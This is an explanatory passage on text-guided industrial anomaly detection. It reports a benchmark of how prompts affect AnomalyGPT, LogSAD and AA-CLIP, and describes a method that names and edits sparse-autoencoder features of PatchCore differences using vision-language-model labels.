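Users who can instruct a detector in words might expect those words to affect its output. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (Samele, Lomurno and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether they do in three systems that accept text: AnomalyGPT, LogSAD and AA-CLIP.

They first kept the MVTec AD photographs the same and changed the prompt. AnomalyGPT's AUROC stayed at 0.974 when they reworded the prompt, deleted the list of possible defects or deleted the description of a normal part. It fell to 0.826 only when they also removed the name of the object. When AnomalyGPT had one reference photograph, removing the name made no difference either. LogSAD's results did not change, and AA-CLIP's changed by less than half a percentage point.

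Next they asked the systems to inspect one part of the product, such as the grey wire inside a cable, and counted defects elsewhere as normal.

| AUROC when inspecting one part | Other images are all defect-free | Other images include defects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 0.903 | 0.663 |
| LogSAD | 0.976 | 0.730 |
| AA-CLIP | 0.791 | 0.647 |

The systems flagged a cable with damaged outer insulation even though the instruction concerned only the grey wire. Their maps still did well at marking defects on the grey wire. The researchers then used a mask to make LogSAD ignore everything outside the named part, which reduced its drop from about 25 points to 8.5. But the mask often cut off part of the defect too, and the maps became much less accurate.

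The last test used photographs of assembled electrical panels from an industrial partner, 99 good and 53 with faults such as a missing screw or swapped cables. With a prompt for each kind of fault, AUROC was 0.712 for AnomalyGPT, 0.505 for LogSAD and 0.315 for AA-CLIP. LogSAD did no better than chance, and AA-CLIP usually scored good panels as more anomalous than faulty ones. Naming the fault in the prompt made AnomalyGPT's maps much more accurate but did not raise its AUROC, which was 0.786 with a general prompt.

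These experiments show that an operator can't rely on a written instruction to change what counts as a defect. Samele and colleagues left out general vision-language models, which may follow instructions better, because they don't produce anomaly maps. The experiments also test only the text given to a detector, so they don't directly show whether the text a detector produces is faithful.

### Naming the parts of a PatchCore difference

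PatchCore computes the full difference between a patch and its nearest normal neighbour but keeps only its length. De Santis and colleagues recover some of what this throws away. They break the difference r = z − m into features, each of which is a direction vₖ in the space of differences, using a sparse autoencoder. For each patch, it computes

hₖ = max(vₖ · r, 0)

and keeps only the four largest of 64 values. Adding up hₖvₖ for those four gives an approximation of r. Because negative values become zero, darker and brighter need separate features, so the sign that a distance loses comes back.

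A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then receives patches where a feature is strong, similar patches where it is inactive, and pictures of normal items. The model describes the feature and labels it "anomaly", "distractor" (harmless variation such as lighting) or "uncertain". It described one feature as "upside-down (flipped) packet label" and another as "localized glossy glare or specular highlight". Labelling all 64 features for one product costs about three dollars.

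The labels then guide changes to the detector. It sets distractor features to zero, multiplies anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, and leaves the rest alone:

edited difference = r + Σₖ (new hₖ − old hₖ) vₖ

PatchCore adds the edited difference back to the stored vector and scores the result as usual. To see the effect using the brackets from earlier, suppose the feature "brighter" (1, 0) is labelled a distractor, "rougher" (0, 1) an anomaly, and "darker" (−1, 0) uncertain. Suppose also that the factor is 2 and the nearest stored patch stays the same.

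| Patch | Difference | Distance before | Edited difference | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scuff | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 8) | 8 |
| Glare | (5, 0) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Oil stain | (−5, 0) | 5 | (−5, 0) | 5 |

Three patches that had the same colour on the map now have different ones, and each comes with a name for what differs.

On 40 products from four benchmarks, the edits raised the average AUROC from 0.8724 to 0.8857. De Santis and colleagues compared the edits with several alternatives and repeated the test on three products photographed with changed lighting, positions or backgrounds.

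| | 40 products | Three products, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore unchanged | 0.8724 | 0.6069 |
| Extra normal images in the memory bank | 0.8751 | 0.6131 |
| Edits to random features | 0.8545 | 0.6062 |
| Edits chosen by each feature's own AUROC | 0.8811 | 0.5638 |
| Edits chosen by the language model's labels | 0.8857 | 0.6599 |

On the 40 products, checking which features scored higher on known defects gave about two thirds of the gain without any words. The labels made more difference under changed conditions. A feature that happened to separate good parts from bad ones in a few photographs may have been responding to the lighting, and a description can reveal that. This result is promising but not conclusive, because it comes from only three products. The edits also lowered AUROC slightly on MVTec LOCO, which includes missing and surplus parts, and on a five-product test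 with an older borrowed network.

To check the labels, the researchers removed or doubled one feature at a time on 43 products. Removing an "anomaly" feature lowered the scores of defective items more than those of good ones, and doubling it raised them more. For "distractor" features, the difference between good and defective items was not statistically significant. The labels are right on average, but no one has established what any single feature means. When two other models labelled the features for ten products, pairs of models agreed on 68–81% of the labels. Edits based on any of the three sets of labels still improved detection.

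The method needs defective examples, typically about ten per product, to learn the features and choose the factor. De Santis and colleagues call the descriptions hypotheses and did not test whether they help inspectors.

The features also leave out much of what PatchCore measures. On new images, the cosine similarity between a difference and its approximation was about 0.5, which suggests that the features account for roughly a quarter of the squared distance on a typical patch. Scoring only the remainder, without the features, gave an AUROC of 0.8697, almost as high as for the complete detector. A description such as "bent or misaligned header pins" can therefore identify something that raised the score, even though most of the score comes from differences that the features don't capture.
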